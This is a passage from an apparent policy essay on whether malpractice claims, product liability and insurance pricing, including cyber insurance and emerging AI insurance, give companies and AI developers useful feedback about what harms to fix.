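| No injury | 37 | 6 (16%) | 31 (84%) |

The system wrongly paid 151 patients whose files showed no error or no injury, and it paid nothing to 236 patients who had been injured by an error.

Reviewers found an error in 62% of these claims and in 81% of those that ended in a payment, so a payment is moderately better evidence of a mistake than a claim alone. But claims took an average of five years from injury to outcome, and a third took six years or more. Waiting for that evidence therefore delays what a defendant learns by several years. Ignoring the claims it defeats would also be unwise, since 37% of the unpaid claims involved an error.

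Even claims in which reviewers found no error can be worth examining. *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (Schwartz 2013) points out that almost half of them were close calls or had at least slight evidence to support them. The reviewers may also have misjudged some claims, because they knew how each patient had fared, and a bad outcome can make a reasonable decision look careless. A chatbot's conversation log should make it easier to tell whether an answer was wrong, but not whether it caused the injury.

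### Pooling files from many insurers

In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists made up 3% of insured American doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid to injured patients, and their premiums were rising sharply. In 1984 the American Society of Anesthesiologists responded by starting several safety programs. One of them, the Closed Claims Project, collected malpractice files from insurers across the country to find out how anesthesia was injuring people. Cheney (1999), who directed the project, describes how it worked in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*.

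Practicing anesthesiologists visited the insurers as volunteers, read the files and filled in a standard form for each one. A typical file held the hospital and anesthesia records, statements from the staff, expert reviews, summaries of depositions (testimony given under oath before trial) and the amount paid. By 1999 the project had collected more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers. It had recruited insurers that covered about 14,500 of the roughly 23,000 anesthesiologists practicing in the United States.

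In 14 of the first 900 claims, a young, healthy patient under spinal anesthesia had suddenly gone into cardiac arrest. The staff had responded appropriately every time, yet six patients died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage. Any one of these cases would have looked like bad luck, and a court might well have found no negligence. Seeing them together, the researchers suspected that the spinal block was preventing chest compressions from pushing enough blood to the brain. They advised doctors to give epinephrine early, when the patient's heart rate and blood pressure first drop severely. Later reports by other doctors supported the advice.

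Breathing problems were a much bigger category, accounting for 522 of 1,541 claims in a 1990 analysis, and 85% of those patients had died or suffered brain damage. Often the patient hadn't received enough air, or the doctor had put the breathing tube into the esophagus instead of the windpipe. Two fairly new devices could catch these failures within minutes. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which shows whether the tube is in the right place.

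The society had adopted its first monitoring standards in 1986. Its standards committee later considered the project's findings when it decided to require oximeters during surgery and in the recovery room, and a carbon dioxide test to confirm the breathing tube's position. Cheney notes that no other substantial evidence covered the whole country at the time, though he doesn't say that the committee needed the claims to reach these decisions.

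Doctors could hardly have learned this from verdicts, because severe anesthesia injuries are so rare that even a large hospital sees few of them, and most claims never reach a verdict. A jury also has to decide whether one doctor was careless, while the project's reviewers could look for causes that had nothing to do with carelessness. Nobody could trace a database entry to its source, which presumably made insurers more willing to take part.

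### Whether the monitors made the difference

The pattern of injuries did change. *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (Posner 2001), which covers 5,480 claims, reports that breathing problems fell from 36% of claims for injuries in the 1970s to 14% in the 1990s, and that death and brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. According to Schwartz, anesthesia errors fell over about a decade from one in every 10,000 to 20,000 patients to one in 200,000, and legal scholars widely credit the review of closed claims for the drop.

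That probably gives the new monitors too much credit. In 2006 the project's researchers analyzed 6,894 claims and found that the share involving death or brain damage had fallen steadily from 1975 to 2000, with the odds dropping by about 5% a year. Doctors had used the monitors in 6% of the cases from 1985 and in 70% of those from 1989. The decline didn't speed up in those years, as it should have if the monitors were the main reason for the improvement.

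The monitors may still have prevented the injuries that doctors bought them to prevent. Among claims for death and brain damage, breathing problems became less common and heart and circulation problems more common, until each accounted for about 28%. But a smaller share of claims doesn't have to mean fewer injuries. The share of severe injuries would also fall, for example, if patients sued more often over minor ones. Cheney acknowledges this and says that closed claims can help form hypotheses but can't test them. The project had no data on how many anesthetics the insured doctors had given, so it couldn't calculate the risk of any injury.

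It was also slow, with claims entering the database an average of five years after the injury. The society published guidelines in 1993 for patients in whom breathing tubes are hard to place, and six years later Cheney expected to wait several more years before the claims could show whether the guidelines had helped. The delay was tolerable because human airways, unlike AI models, don't change in that time.

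The project dealt with one of these problems by collecting data outside lawsuits. The claims it had gathered included many unexplained cardiac arrests in children, so in 1994 it helped to set up a separate registry for them. By 1999, 63 institutions had reported nearly 300 arrests among more than a million children's anesthetics, which let the researchers calculate a rate of 2.7 per 10,000. An AI developer could calculate similar rates faster from its own logs.

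### Discounts for using the monitors

Insurers gave doctors a financial reason to follow the monitoring standards. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) describes the first such agreement, which the Massachusetts insurance commissioner approved in 1987. Anesthesiologists who promised to follow the standards and use both devices where appropriate received 15% or 20% off their premiums, depending on the type of policy. The insurer also moved them into cheaper risk classes. Their annual rate, excluding the discount, fell from $24,268 to $17,219 by July 1990, and the 20% discount reduced it to about $13,800.

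From 1975 to mid-1987, this insurer received six to eight claims a year from patients injured by lack of oxygen. Six more arrived in the second half of 1987, none against a doctor in the program. The insurer then received no such claims for 15 months and two in the following 11 months. The numbers are small, and careful doctors may have been the first to sign up. The drop also came suspiciously fast. Patients often take a year or more to file a claim, so the insurer should still have received some claims in 1988 about operations from before the program.

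Insurers in other states followed. A Texas insurer introduced a 6% discount in 1987 and later raised it to 25%, while a Louisiana insurer required oximeters and gave a 20% discount. A Colorado insurer offered guidelines without a discount and also reported fewer claims. This suggests that the guidelines may have mattered at least as much as the discounts, though fewer claims alone can't establish that either group of doctors became safer.

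Doctors under these agreements knew which two devices to use because their profession had already decided. The discount gave them a reason to follow that standard, and the insurer didn't have to convey through the price what the standard was.

The Massachusetts agreement came three years before the large analysis of breathing problems, so events did not follow a simple sequence in which the project read the files, the society wrote the standards and the insurers then rewarded them. Doctors already suspected that better monitoring would help, and the pooled claims gave them much stronger grounds for insisting on it.

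### What hospitals say they learn

Individual hospitals have far fewer claim files to work with. To find out how hospitals use theirs, Schwartz surveyed a national association of more than 5,000 risk managers and similar staff in 2012, and 413 replied. She also held 35 long interviews with people responsible for risk and patient safety.

| Source of information | Respondents who often or sometimes use it for safety work | Respondents who find it very or somewhat useful |
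| --- | --- | --- |
| Notices of claim and complaints | 86% | 73% |
| Trends across claims | 86% | 84% |
| Evidence from discovery | 81% | 80% |
| Closed claims | 76% | 73% |

Respondents rated the hospital's own incident reports more highly than any of these. But incident reports depend on somebody noticing a mistake when it happens. If a doctor misreads an X-ray as normal, nobody knows to file a report. The patient may be diagnosed with lung cancer at another hospital three years later, and the first hospital learns of its mistake when he sues.

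A study of one Boston hospital supports this account. Almost 25% of its malpractice claims alleged errors in diagnosis or treatment. Such errors made up 12% of patients' complaints and only 1.1% of staff incident reports. Executives who walked the wards talking to staff never heard about these errors. Staff also fail to report mistakes they know about. In a hospital that the legal scholar Lori Andrews studied, fewer than 14% of the patients who brought claims had an incident report on file.

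The man whose chatbot reassured him about a mole is in a similar position. If he sues two years later, the developer gets that feedback late, but it may not hear about him any other way.

In Schwartz's survey, 58% of respondents said that more than a tenth of the claims they received alleged negligence they hadn't known about. This was more common in large hospitals, where a risk manager is less likely to hear about a mistake from colleagues.

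About 72% of respondents also said that discovery often or sometimes turned up new facts about incidents their hospital had already investigated. One risk manager described witnesses who said they had never seen the hospital's policy until a lawyer showed it to them. In another case, a woman bled to death after giving birth, and her doctor's colleagues concluded that the death was unfortunate but not malpractice. After her family sued, the hospital's insurer consulted three or four outside experts, who all criticized the care. The insurer took their opinions to the chief medical officer and pressed for changes in obstetrics and for tougher internal reviews.

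A group of similar claims can lead a hospital to make a specific change. After noticing several claims about blood clots in the lungs, one hospital changed its electronic records so that staff had to assess each patient's risk of clots. Its risk manager called the result "hugely effective". Another hospital found that patients with prostate cancer weren't coming back for treatment after being correctly diagnosed. It had noticed a cluster of claims about the disease and reasonably assumed that the problem was diagnosis. It set up a system to follow up with these patients. In both cases, staff learned from the claims which area of care to investigate, and they had to investigate before they knew what to fix.

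Some respondents found lawsuits less useful, and just under 5% rarely or never used litigation for safety work. One interviewee couldn't remember learning anything new from a lawsuit in 13 years, and another said that her hospital hardly ever used the large amount of information in its lawsuits. A third interviewee thought that lawsuits focus people's attention but that fear and anger interfere with learning. Hospital staff know that claims are a skewed sample and told Schwartz that they take this into account.

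Schwartz acknowledges that the survey has limits. Only about 8% of the association's members replied, and those who value lawsuits as a source of information may have been more likely to reply. Risk managers handle claims for a living, which gives them a reason to think that claims are useful. Schwartz also asked them whether they learned from lawsuits but did not measure whether fewer patients got hurt.

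Their answers can still be reconciled with the many studies in which higher liability risk brought no measurable improvement in hospital care. A hospital can learn as much from the file on a claim that costs it $50,000 as from the file on one that costs it $500,000. If lawsuits improve care mainly through the facts in the file, then raising or lowering damages won't change care much unless it also changes which patients sue. Or the lessons may be real but too few to affect a state's injury rates.

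Not every organization that gets sued learns from it. In earlier research, Schwartz found that only a small fraction of American police departments seemed to use lawsuits to improve their performance. Police officers and doctors are both sued often, but hospitals employ people to study mistakes, and accreditors require hospitals to investigate the serious ones.

### Whether fear of lawsuits keeps mistakes hidden

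Many doctors and patient-safety experts believe that lawsuits make it harder for hospitals to learn from their mistakes. *To Err Is Human*, an influential 1999 report by the Institute of Medicine, argued that the threat of malpractice suits discourages people from disclosing errors, because whatever they say or write may end up in court.

Hyman and Silver reviewed the evidence and found no rigorous study showing that fear of lawsuits discourages error reporting. Doctors report too few errors both in specialties where lawsuits are common and in those where they are rare. Doctors in New Zealand, which compensates injured patients regardless of fault, report almost as few as American doctors do. Hyman and Silver blame underreporting on medicine's habit of shaming people who make mistakes and on a payment system in which safer care often loses money.

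The University of Michigan's health system began to admit its errors and offer compensation in the early 2000s, and the number of claims patients filed against it fell from 136 in 1999 to 61 in 2006. Other changes may have contributed, but the fall is hard to reconcile with the fear that admitting errors would be ruinous. About 81% of the hospitals in Schwartz's survey had a policy of apologizing when they concluded that their care had been unreasonable. Such policies were about as common in states where lawyers could use the apology in court as in states where they couldn't.

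This is persuasive evidence that fear of lawsuits isn't the main reason doctors stay silent. But the interviews also contain clear cases where this fear limited what hospitals looked into. In South Carolina, plaintiffs can obtain nurses' reviews of each other's work but not doctors'. The risk manager of one hospital there said it holds no nurse reviews for that reason, although they could be very useful. Two hospitals avoided discussing the details of open lawsuits until they gained federal protection for their safety discussions. One had changed policies because of a lawsuit without telling its staff why.

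Hospitals became more open while the law was also protecting many of their internal discussions. Every state shields some peer reviews from plaintiffs, and a 2005 federal law protects information that hospitals gather through designated patient safety organizations. AI developers generally have no comparable protection. If they route an investigation through their lawyers, fewer engineers may read the findings. Insurers' lawyers similarly limit what investigators write down after a cyberattack. The medical evidence doesn't refute Ramakrishnan's argument that liability could discourage developers from investigating, because hospitals have to investigate serious injuries and plaintiffs often can't obtain the results.

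### What manufacturers learned

Manufacturers have said much less about learning from lawsuits. In *Products Liability*, written for a federal commission on product safety, Whitford (1970) looked for reported cases from 1965 to 1969 about the design of household products or their warnings. He wrote to 22 of the manufacturers, and 17 answered. Of those, 11 could say what had happened to the product since. None had changed a design or a warning in direct response to a court's decision.

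Only three of the 11 companies had clearly lost their cases, so most had little reason to change anything. One of the three, a maker of furnace parts, kept its design because it still thought the design was sound. Another, a maker of baby equipment, had to pay more than $100,000. It had redesigned the product before any court ruled, and said it did so because the technology had improved. But the experience had made it treat possible lawsuits as an important factor in later designs. Companies might also have been reluctant to admit that a lawsuit had prompted a repair, since other injured customers could take that as a confession.

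Whitford also found out why so little information reached companies. Verdicts came two to five years after the injury. Many companies passed every claim to their insurers and never learned how it ended. One had heard nothing about its own case since 1967, although an appeal court had since published a decision in its favor. Whitford also asked makers of rotary lawnmowers, who faced many lawsuits, whether they kept track of cases against their competitors. Of the seven who gave full answers, only one clearly did, and two said that litigation had affected their designs.

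The economists George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed product safety officials at major manufacturers for RAND's *Designing Safer Products* (1983), the study that Goldberg and Zipursky cite in liability's favor. According to the summary in Morrow's *Technology Issues and Product Liability* (1994), companies learned from product liability that they had to make safe products, but not how to make them safe or how safe was safe enough.

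Not knowing how to make a product safer is a different complaint from not knowing how safe to make it. A company with the first problem needs facts about what went wrong, which a good case record can provide. In Shavell's theory, a company with the second problem should be able to work out the answer from what it has to pay for the harm it causes. If safety officials still couldn't tell how much safety was enough, the amounts their companies had to pay were probably too erratic to guide them.

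Engineers can still look for dangers without knowing what a court would require. Morrow describes a practice he calls "defensive design", in which engineers work out in advance how each part might fail, test the worst cases, and have a team of specialists review the product's whole life. This may reveal dangers that no customer has yet sued over, but it also leaves a written record that a plaintiff could use against the company, like the tests in Ramakrishnan's argument.

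Garber (1993), in *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices*, drew partly on interviews at three large drug companies. He concluded that liability had encouraged investment in safer medical devices but had also led companies to withdraw products that doctors generally considered beneficial.

Companies differ widely in who reads the claims. One of the lawnmower makers left most of the work to its insurer but made sure its research and engineering department heard about every claim. An AI developer could easily do the same, or it could repeat the arrangement that was more common in 1970. In the warfarin case, its insurer might then pay the woman and close the file before anyone who trains the model read her conversation.

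## Whether insurance prices tell companies what to fix

If an insurer pays the woman in the warfarin case, the chatbot's developer will bear the cost mainly through its next premium, which will probably change very little. Insurers can also inspect a company, require precautions and refuse to cover certain activities, and some of these tools are far more specific than a price. Cyber insurers had two decades to use them, and the results were mostly disappointing.

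### How insurers build a premium

An insurer first sorts customers into classes. *Individual Risk Rating* (Sherwood 2001), a chapter of an actuarial textbook, explains that the standard rate for a class is what its average member should pay. The insurer multiplies this rate by the customer's exposure, a measure of how much risky business the customer does, such as its payroll or sales.

Suppose an insurer puts makers of health chatbots in one class and expects their claims to cost $4 for every $1,000 of revenue. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would then pay $2 million a year, before any charge for the insurer's expenses and profit.

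The insurer may then adjust the premium for the developer's own claims, which is called experience rating. In practice, members of a class differ in risk, and some are large enough for the insurer to learn something about their risk from their past claims. Sherwood points out that if all the members were alike, any difference between their claims would be luck, and there would be nothing to adjust for.

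The price also depends on the policy's terms. A policy has a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay, and usually a deductible, which is the part of each loss that the customer pays first. It may also exclude some kinds of harm or require certain precautions. A developer with a $1 million deductible would still bear the full cost of most ordinary injuries.

### How much a company's own claims count

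Actuaries combine a customer's record with the class average using a weight, Z, which they call credibility:

premium = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × class average

If Z is 1, the premium depends only on the customer's own claims. If Z is 0, it ignores them.

Under a common textbook standard, a customer's record gets full weight when the number of claims has a 90% chance of being within 5% of its true average. If claims arrive independently and n are expected, the standard deviation is √n, or 1/√n as a share of the total. In a normal distribution, 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. So 1.645/√n must equal 0.05, which makes n about 1,082. For customers with fewer claims, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Introduction to Credibility* (2012) gives a square root rule:

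Z = √(n/1,082)

Suppose the developer has made its chatbot much safer than its competitors', and claims against it cost $1 million a year, half the average for its class. Its premium depends on how many claims that figure is based on.

| Claims in the developer's record | Z | Premium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.14 | $1.86 million |
| 250 | 0.48 | $1.52 million |
| 500 | 0.68 | $1.32 million |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | $1.04 million |

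With 20 claims, a developer that does half as much harm as its competitors saves only 7% on its premium. It saves 14 cents for every dollar of harm it prevents, while an uninsured developer would save the full dollar. If the insurer averages claims over three years, the 14 cents will arrive in three yearly installments.

The rule above treats all claims as equal in size. In another session of the same course, the Casualty Actuarial Society gives an example where the standard deviation of claim sizes is 1.5 times their average. Full credibility then requires about 3,517 claims, and 20 claims get a weight of only 0.08.

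Losses from generative AI vary far more than that. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists losses from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. If the standard deviation were ten times the average loss, the same formula would require about 109,000 claims.

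Insurers have good reason to give small records so little weight. A company with 20 claims can easily have a bad year by chance, so if insurers adjusted premiums for every claim, they would often penalize blameless companies.

Even a developer with 1,082 claims would receive a single premium, from which it couldn't tell whether drug interactions or missed cancers had cost more. An insurer could price the precautions separately, for example by offering $200,000 off if the chatbot reliably checks for drug interactions. The developer would then know exactly what to do, but someone would first have to find out that the check works and roughly how much harm it prevents.

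### Insurers as private regulators

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue think insurers are well placed to find out what companies should fix. They argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can regulate safety better than governments in some areas. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they write that insurance turns "the vague threat of liability into a concrete set of harm-reducing measures".

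They argue that an insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can win customers from its competitors by requiring the precaution and lowering its premiums. Once it has sold a policy, it also keeps the savings from any accident it helps to prevent. A company may know exactly which precautions it takes but not how much good each one does, which an insurer with thousands of claims can estimate. In Shavell's model, companies have to know how much each precaution reduces the chance of an accident, and an insurer could supply that information.

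In most of their examples, insurers do more than set a price. Product liability insurers review a manufacturer's designs, quality controls and warnings. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill is built. Car insurers have often taken 20% off premiums for installing Lojack, a transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, and they pay for crash tests. Insurers' adjusters investigate claims and, over time, turn vague legal standards into simple rules.

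These tools differ a lot in how much a developer could learn from them. An auditor might discover, before anyone gets hurt, that a chatbot loses track of medicines after 20 messages. An insurer that requires a precaution gives the developer a specific instruction, though it may be the wrong one. A claims investigator could assemble most of the case record, but the engineers can learn from it only if they receive it. A developer learns from an exclusion only that the insurer won't pay for some activity, and perhaps not why.

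Two other legal scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, replied in 2022 that insurers seldom make the world safer than it would be without insurance. Suppose a developer with ten safety engineers buys insurance, decides it can manage with four, and then hires three more because its insurer insists. The insurer has reduced harm compared with insurance that didn't require the hires, but the developer still has three fewer safety engineers than before it was insured. Abraham and Schwarcz call this damage control and think it describes nearly everything insurers do to limit moral hazard.

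Competition among insurers can also work against safety. An insurer that demands a thorough audit may lose the customer to one that asks only for a form, and if an insurer pays for safety research, its rivals will use the results. In a favorable Jotwell review of Ben-Shahar and Logue's article, Sharkey noted that some of their claims still needed empirical testing.

Both sides agree that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but they disagree about how often. Discounts for anesthesiologists who used the right monitors may be one example. Abraham and Schwarcz are right to compare insured companies with uninsured ones, and by that test Ben-Shahar and Logue's examples are weaker evidence than they seem. But an insurer can weaken a company's motive to be careful and still teach it how to be careful. For a developer that already wants to prevent injuries, that knowledge may matter more than the weakened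 motive.

### Experience rating and workplace injuries

Workers' compensation offers some of the best evidence that insurance prices can improve safety. American employers generally have to buy this insurance, which pays injured workers regardless of fault, and insurers have long used experience rating to set the premiums. Ben-Shahar and Logue report some direct evidence that experience rating has made workplaces safer, especially at larger companies. The credibility formula would predict this difference, because only a large employer has enough injuries for its own record to affect its premium.

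A 2007 systematic review by the economist Emile Tompa and his colleagues found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries. But researchers often have to measure injuries by counting claims, and employers can reduce claims by disputing them or discouraging workers from filing. Some of the apparent drop in injuries may therefore be only a drop in claims.

The AI insurance researcher Cristian Trout gives a more dramatic figure in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers responsible for injuries and insurers' engineers had begun inspecting factories. Machinery and working practices also changed a great deal in those years, so insurers weren't responsible for the whole decline. It's also hard to separate the effect of premiums from that of inspections. Inspections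 could give a factory owner more specific information, because an engineer could show him which machine was hurting workers, while a rising premium could only indicate that too many were getting hurt.

Workplace injuries are also unusually easy to insure. They are common, most of them are obvious at once, and nobody has to prove fault. Few injuries from chatbots share any of these features.

### What happened with cyber insurance

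Cyber insurance covers companies against hacking and data theft. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to help the market grow. Officials expected insurers to collect data on attacks, work out which defenses stopped them, and offer discounts to companies that used those defenses. Insurers could also revise their policies every year, while a regulator might take many years to write one rule. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how little of what officials expected happened. Schwarcz had already criticized the idea of insurers as regulators in earlier work with Abraham.

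Insurers lacked data on cyberattacks from the start. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when someone stole their personal information, and similar requirements spread across the United States. But companies mostly didn't have to report other attacks, such as ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Many kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Early policies therefore covered little besides data breaches. Attackers also changed their methods when companies improved their defenses, which made past claims a poor guide to future losses.

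In 2019 and 2020, insurers received an unexpected wave of ransomware claims. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) describes how they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response. A company whose premium had tripled could infer that ransomware was costing insurers a lot of money, but it learned nothing from the increase about its own defenses.

Insurers also struggled to find out how secure their customers were. Most relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A technical inspection might have found those accounts, but it needed expertise that most insurers didn't have. Customers and brokers disliked intrusive checks, and a competitor was usually willing to skip them.

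Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. That was enough to keep the insurers solvent. But a company that spent heavily on security would pay about the same as a careless one of the same size and industry, so its premium gave it almost no reason to spend the money.

Insurers might have learned from claims which defenses worked if lawyers hadn't limited what investigators wrote down. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. After a cyberattack, a company's lawyers often hire the technical investigators, because a court may then treat the findings as confidential legal advice. Outside lawyers directed 49% of the investigations that the security company CrowdStrike carried out in 2020. Many lawyers told investigators not to recommend improvements,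 and some told them not to write a final report at all.

Insurers almost never received anything in writing and had to rely on phone calls, which one insurer compared to "a game of telephone". A broker described lawyers who presented slides but wouldn't let insurers keep copies or photograph the screen. After the losses of 2020, one underwriter, whose job is to decide whom to insure and at what price, rebuilt a ransomware model "from my understanding and not from real data".

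Insurers accept this partly because they would also have to pay if the customer lost a lawsuit. An honest report might have helped them prevent the next attack, but it could also have helped the other side win the current case. Insurers also worried that demanding reports would drive customers away, and some wouldn't have known how to use them. One insurer tried waiting until it had paid the claim before asking what had gone wrong. Customers and their lawyers often still said little, and the insurer sometimes declined to renew a policy after these conversations, which probably made other customers less willing to talk. Anesthesiologists had an easier time learning from claims because they used files from closed claims and an anonymous database.

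The interviews explain convincingly why insurers learned so little from years of claims, although by 2022 a few had begun to insist on seeing reports before paying large claims. The interviews don't show how many attacks companies could have prevented with better records.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect most AI insurance to have the same problems as cyber insurance. Companies don't have to disclose most AI failures, so insurers will again have little data. Assessing a model's risks is probably harder than assessing an office network's, and experts haven't agreed on which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have lawmakers require companies to report incidents and test their systems than wait for insurers to collect the data.

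### When insurance might reduce harm

Trout wrote his article as a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in the outcome. He did the research before he joined, and the company didn't fund it.

Trout says cyber insurers have recently begun to solve their information problem. Some now scan customers' systems continuously instead of sending a questionnaire once a year, and insurers broadly agree on requiring a few defenses, including multi-factor authentication. Riedenstein's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (2025) also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require it, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which defenses work best. The spread of multi-factor authentication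 at least shows that insurers can get companies to adopt a specific precaution once experts broadly agree that it's worth having.

Trout also argues that crude prices are better than none. A premium based only on a developer's size and how widely it deploys its systems would still rise as the developer expands. That would give the developer a reason to slow down if the whole industry looks dangerous, but it couldn't learn from the premium what to repair.

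In a longer paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout concludes that insurance can make companies safer where they would otherwise be too careless. A homeowner who fireproofs her house also protects her neighbors. She has no financial reason to count that benefit, but a company that insures the whole street does. Similarly, an AI developer that pays for safety research helps its competitors, and one that causes a disaster damages the whole industry's reputation. Developers may also be too careless because they are racing for customers and couldn't pay for the largest harms they might cause, and because young companies tend to underestimate rare disasters.

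An insurer still has to prevent more harm than it causes through moral hazard. Its ability to do so depends on the customers, the type of risk, the type of insurer and how insurers compete. Trout finds that insurers have much less room to improve safety for small risks and injuries to a product's own users, because markets already push companies to prevent those. So even Trout, one of the strongest advocates of AI insurance, wouldn't expect it to do much to prevent cases like the warfarin injury.

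He is more hopeful about insurance against catastrophes, and his main example is nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers were estimating one serious incident for every 400 years of operating a reactor, while the latest government report estimated one for every 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. They also inspected plants and rated their safety, and serious incidents have since become more than ten times rarer. Government inspectors and the industry's own safety programs worked on the same plants, so it's hard to say how much the insurers contributed. But the insurers didn't need a long record of accidents to estimate the danger, which weakens the argument that nobody can price AI risk without one.

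Trout proposes that governments require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, but not against routine harms. Ideally, the developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. It would base each member's premium on that member's risk, pay for safety research and inspect its members. If the developers refused, the government could make existing insurers offer the coverage through a shared pool. Developers couldn't meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

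A mutual with five or six members would have too few for a useful class average, so it would have to base its prices on tests and inspections. That might make its premiums much more informative than most. But the members would also be competitors, and they might agree to be lenient with one another. Trout answers that no single member would control the board. Each would also have to help pay for the others' disasters, which is probably the stronger safeguard.

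Weil reaches a similar conclusion in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), which responds to scholars who want governments to license private organizations that would compete to certify AI developers as safe. Weil objects that a developer would then choose its own auditor. An insurer could lose its own money if it judged a developer too generously.

### The market for AI insurance in 2026

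Many businesses already have insurance for AI that they never asked for, because their general, professional or cyber policies were written before generative AI spread and don't mention it. Insurers call this silent coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC with contributors from Anthropic and OpenAI, says that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents takes this form and that almost nobody has priced it. A hospital that carefully tested its chatbot may therefore pay the same premium as one that never tested its chatbot.

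Insurers have mainly responded by seeking permission to exclude AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions in 2026, and according to The Information, state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Since January 1, insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies. In July, the organization that drafts these standard terms confirmed that it was working on another exclusion, this one for AI agents.

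The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer couldn't learn from that wording which uses are dangerous. But AIG, which also has permission to exclude AI claims, has said it has no current plans to do so. CSIS notes that ordinary liability policies still generally cover bodily injury from defective AI, so the company behind the health app could probably insure itself against the warfarin claim.

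Riedenstein thinks insurers' retreat could improve safety. A company that can't insure its chatbot has to pay for the harm itself, and this could push the industry to develop clearer standards. An uninsured company does save a full dollar for each dollar of harm it prevents, but the industry can want clearer standards without knowing what they should require.

A few specialist insurers offer more specific feedback. Since 2018 the German company Munich Re has sold a policy that pays out if a system performs worse than an agreed level. If a developer insured its chatbot's error rate on drug questions, it would have a price for that one behavior and a number to improve. This works best for narrow tasks with checkable answers.

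Other specialists cover lawsuits and a wider range of failures. Armilla sells up to $25 million of coverage per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. Armilla AI's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* says the company sets terms and prices using outside evaluations and evidence that a customer follows ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An audit against that standard can reveal that nobody at a company is responsible for testing. But the standard covers how an organization manages AI, and a well-managed company's chatbot can still fail to account for the warfarin.

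Trout, Koyejo and colleagues want insurers to rely much more on tests of the AI systems themselves. They argue that claims records go out of date too quickly, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months. Insurers could use test scores to set prices and offer discounts for particular safeguards. They could also require a structured technical report before paying a large claim, which would address the problem that lawyers created in cyber insurance.

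Basing premiums on test results is the most promising way to set insurance prices that developers could learn from, because a test can examine one behavior before it has injured anyone. But the developer would learn what to fix from the test, and the premium would only give it another reason to act. Insurers would also need some claims to check that systems with better scores do less harm. Otherwise, developers might spend money on raising their scores without making their systems less harmful.

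### How the largest developers cover themselves

The companies that build the leading models can't buy nearly enough insurance. CSIS cites a Financial Times report from October 2025 that OpenAI had coverage of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks but faced claims for billions. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Insurers worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of losses at once, so spreading risk across many customers would not protect them.

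Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some of their risks. A parent that pays premiums to its own captive is mostly moving money between its own accounts, unless the captive buys insurance from someone else.

Trout dislikes captive insurers because they aren't independent enough to restrain the parent company. But for ordinary injuries, a developer that insures itself has a much stronger reason to prevent the next claim than one whose premium rises by 14 cents on the dollar, because it pays the full cost of every claim it loses, up to the point where it can't pay. It also controls the claim files, but it has no outsider with money at stake who can examine its systems and compare them with those of other developers.

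The largest developers also use contracts to pass risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to a business customer to what that customer paid it over the previous 12 months. Suppose the company behind the health app had paid $40,000 in fees over that period and then had to pay the woman $300,000. Under those terms, it could recover at most $40,000 from the model's developer. She could still try to sue the developer, since she never signed that contract. But if she sues only the app company, most of the cost will fall on a business that can rewrite its instructions to the model but can't retrain it.

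### Why driving is easier to insure

Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars because crashes are hard to hide. Crashes are also common enough that insurers know very well what ordinary driving costs. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) reports that collisions injure about 5.2 million people a year in the United States.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, did a joint study in 2024. They compared liability claims from 25.3 million miles of driverless travel with a baseline for human drivers built from more than 500,000 claims.

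| Type of claim | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | −88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | −92% |

Waymo stood to benefit from the result, but the gap is far too large to be luck. If its cars had injured people as often as human drivers do, the chance of two or fewer injury claims would have been about two in a billion. Waymo and Swiss Re's first comparison, in 2023, covered only 3.8 million miles. It found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims.

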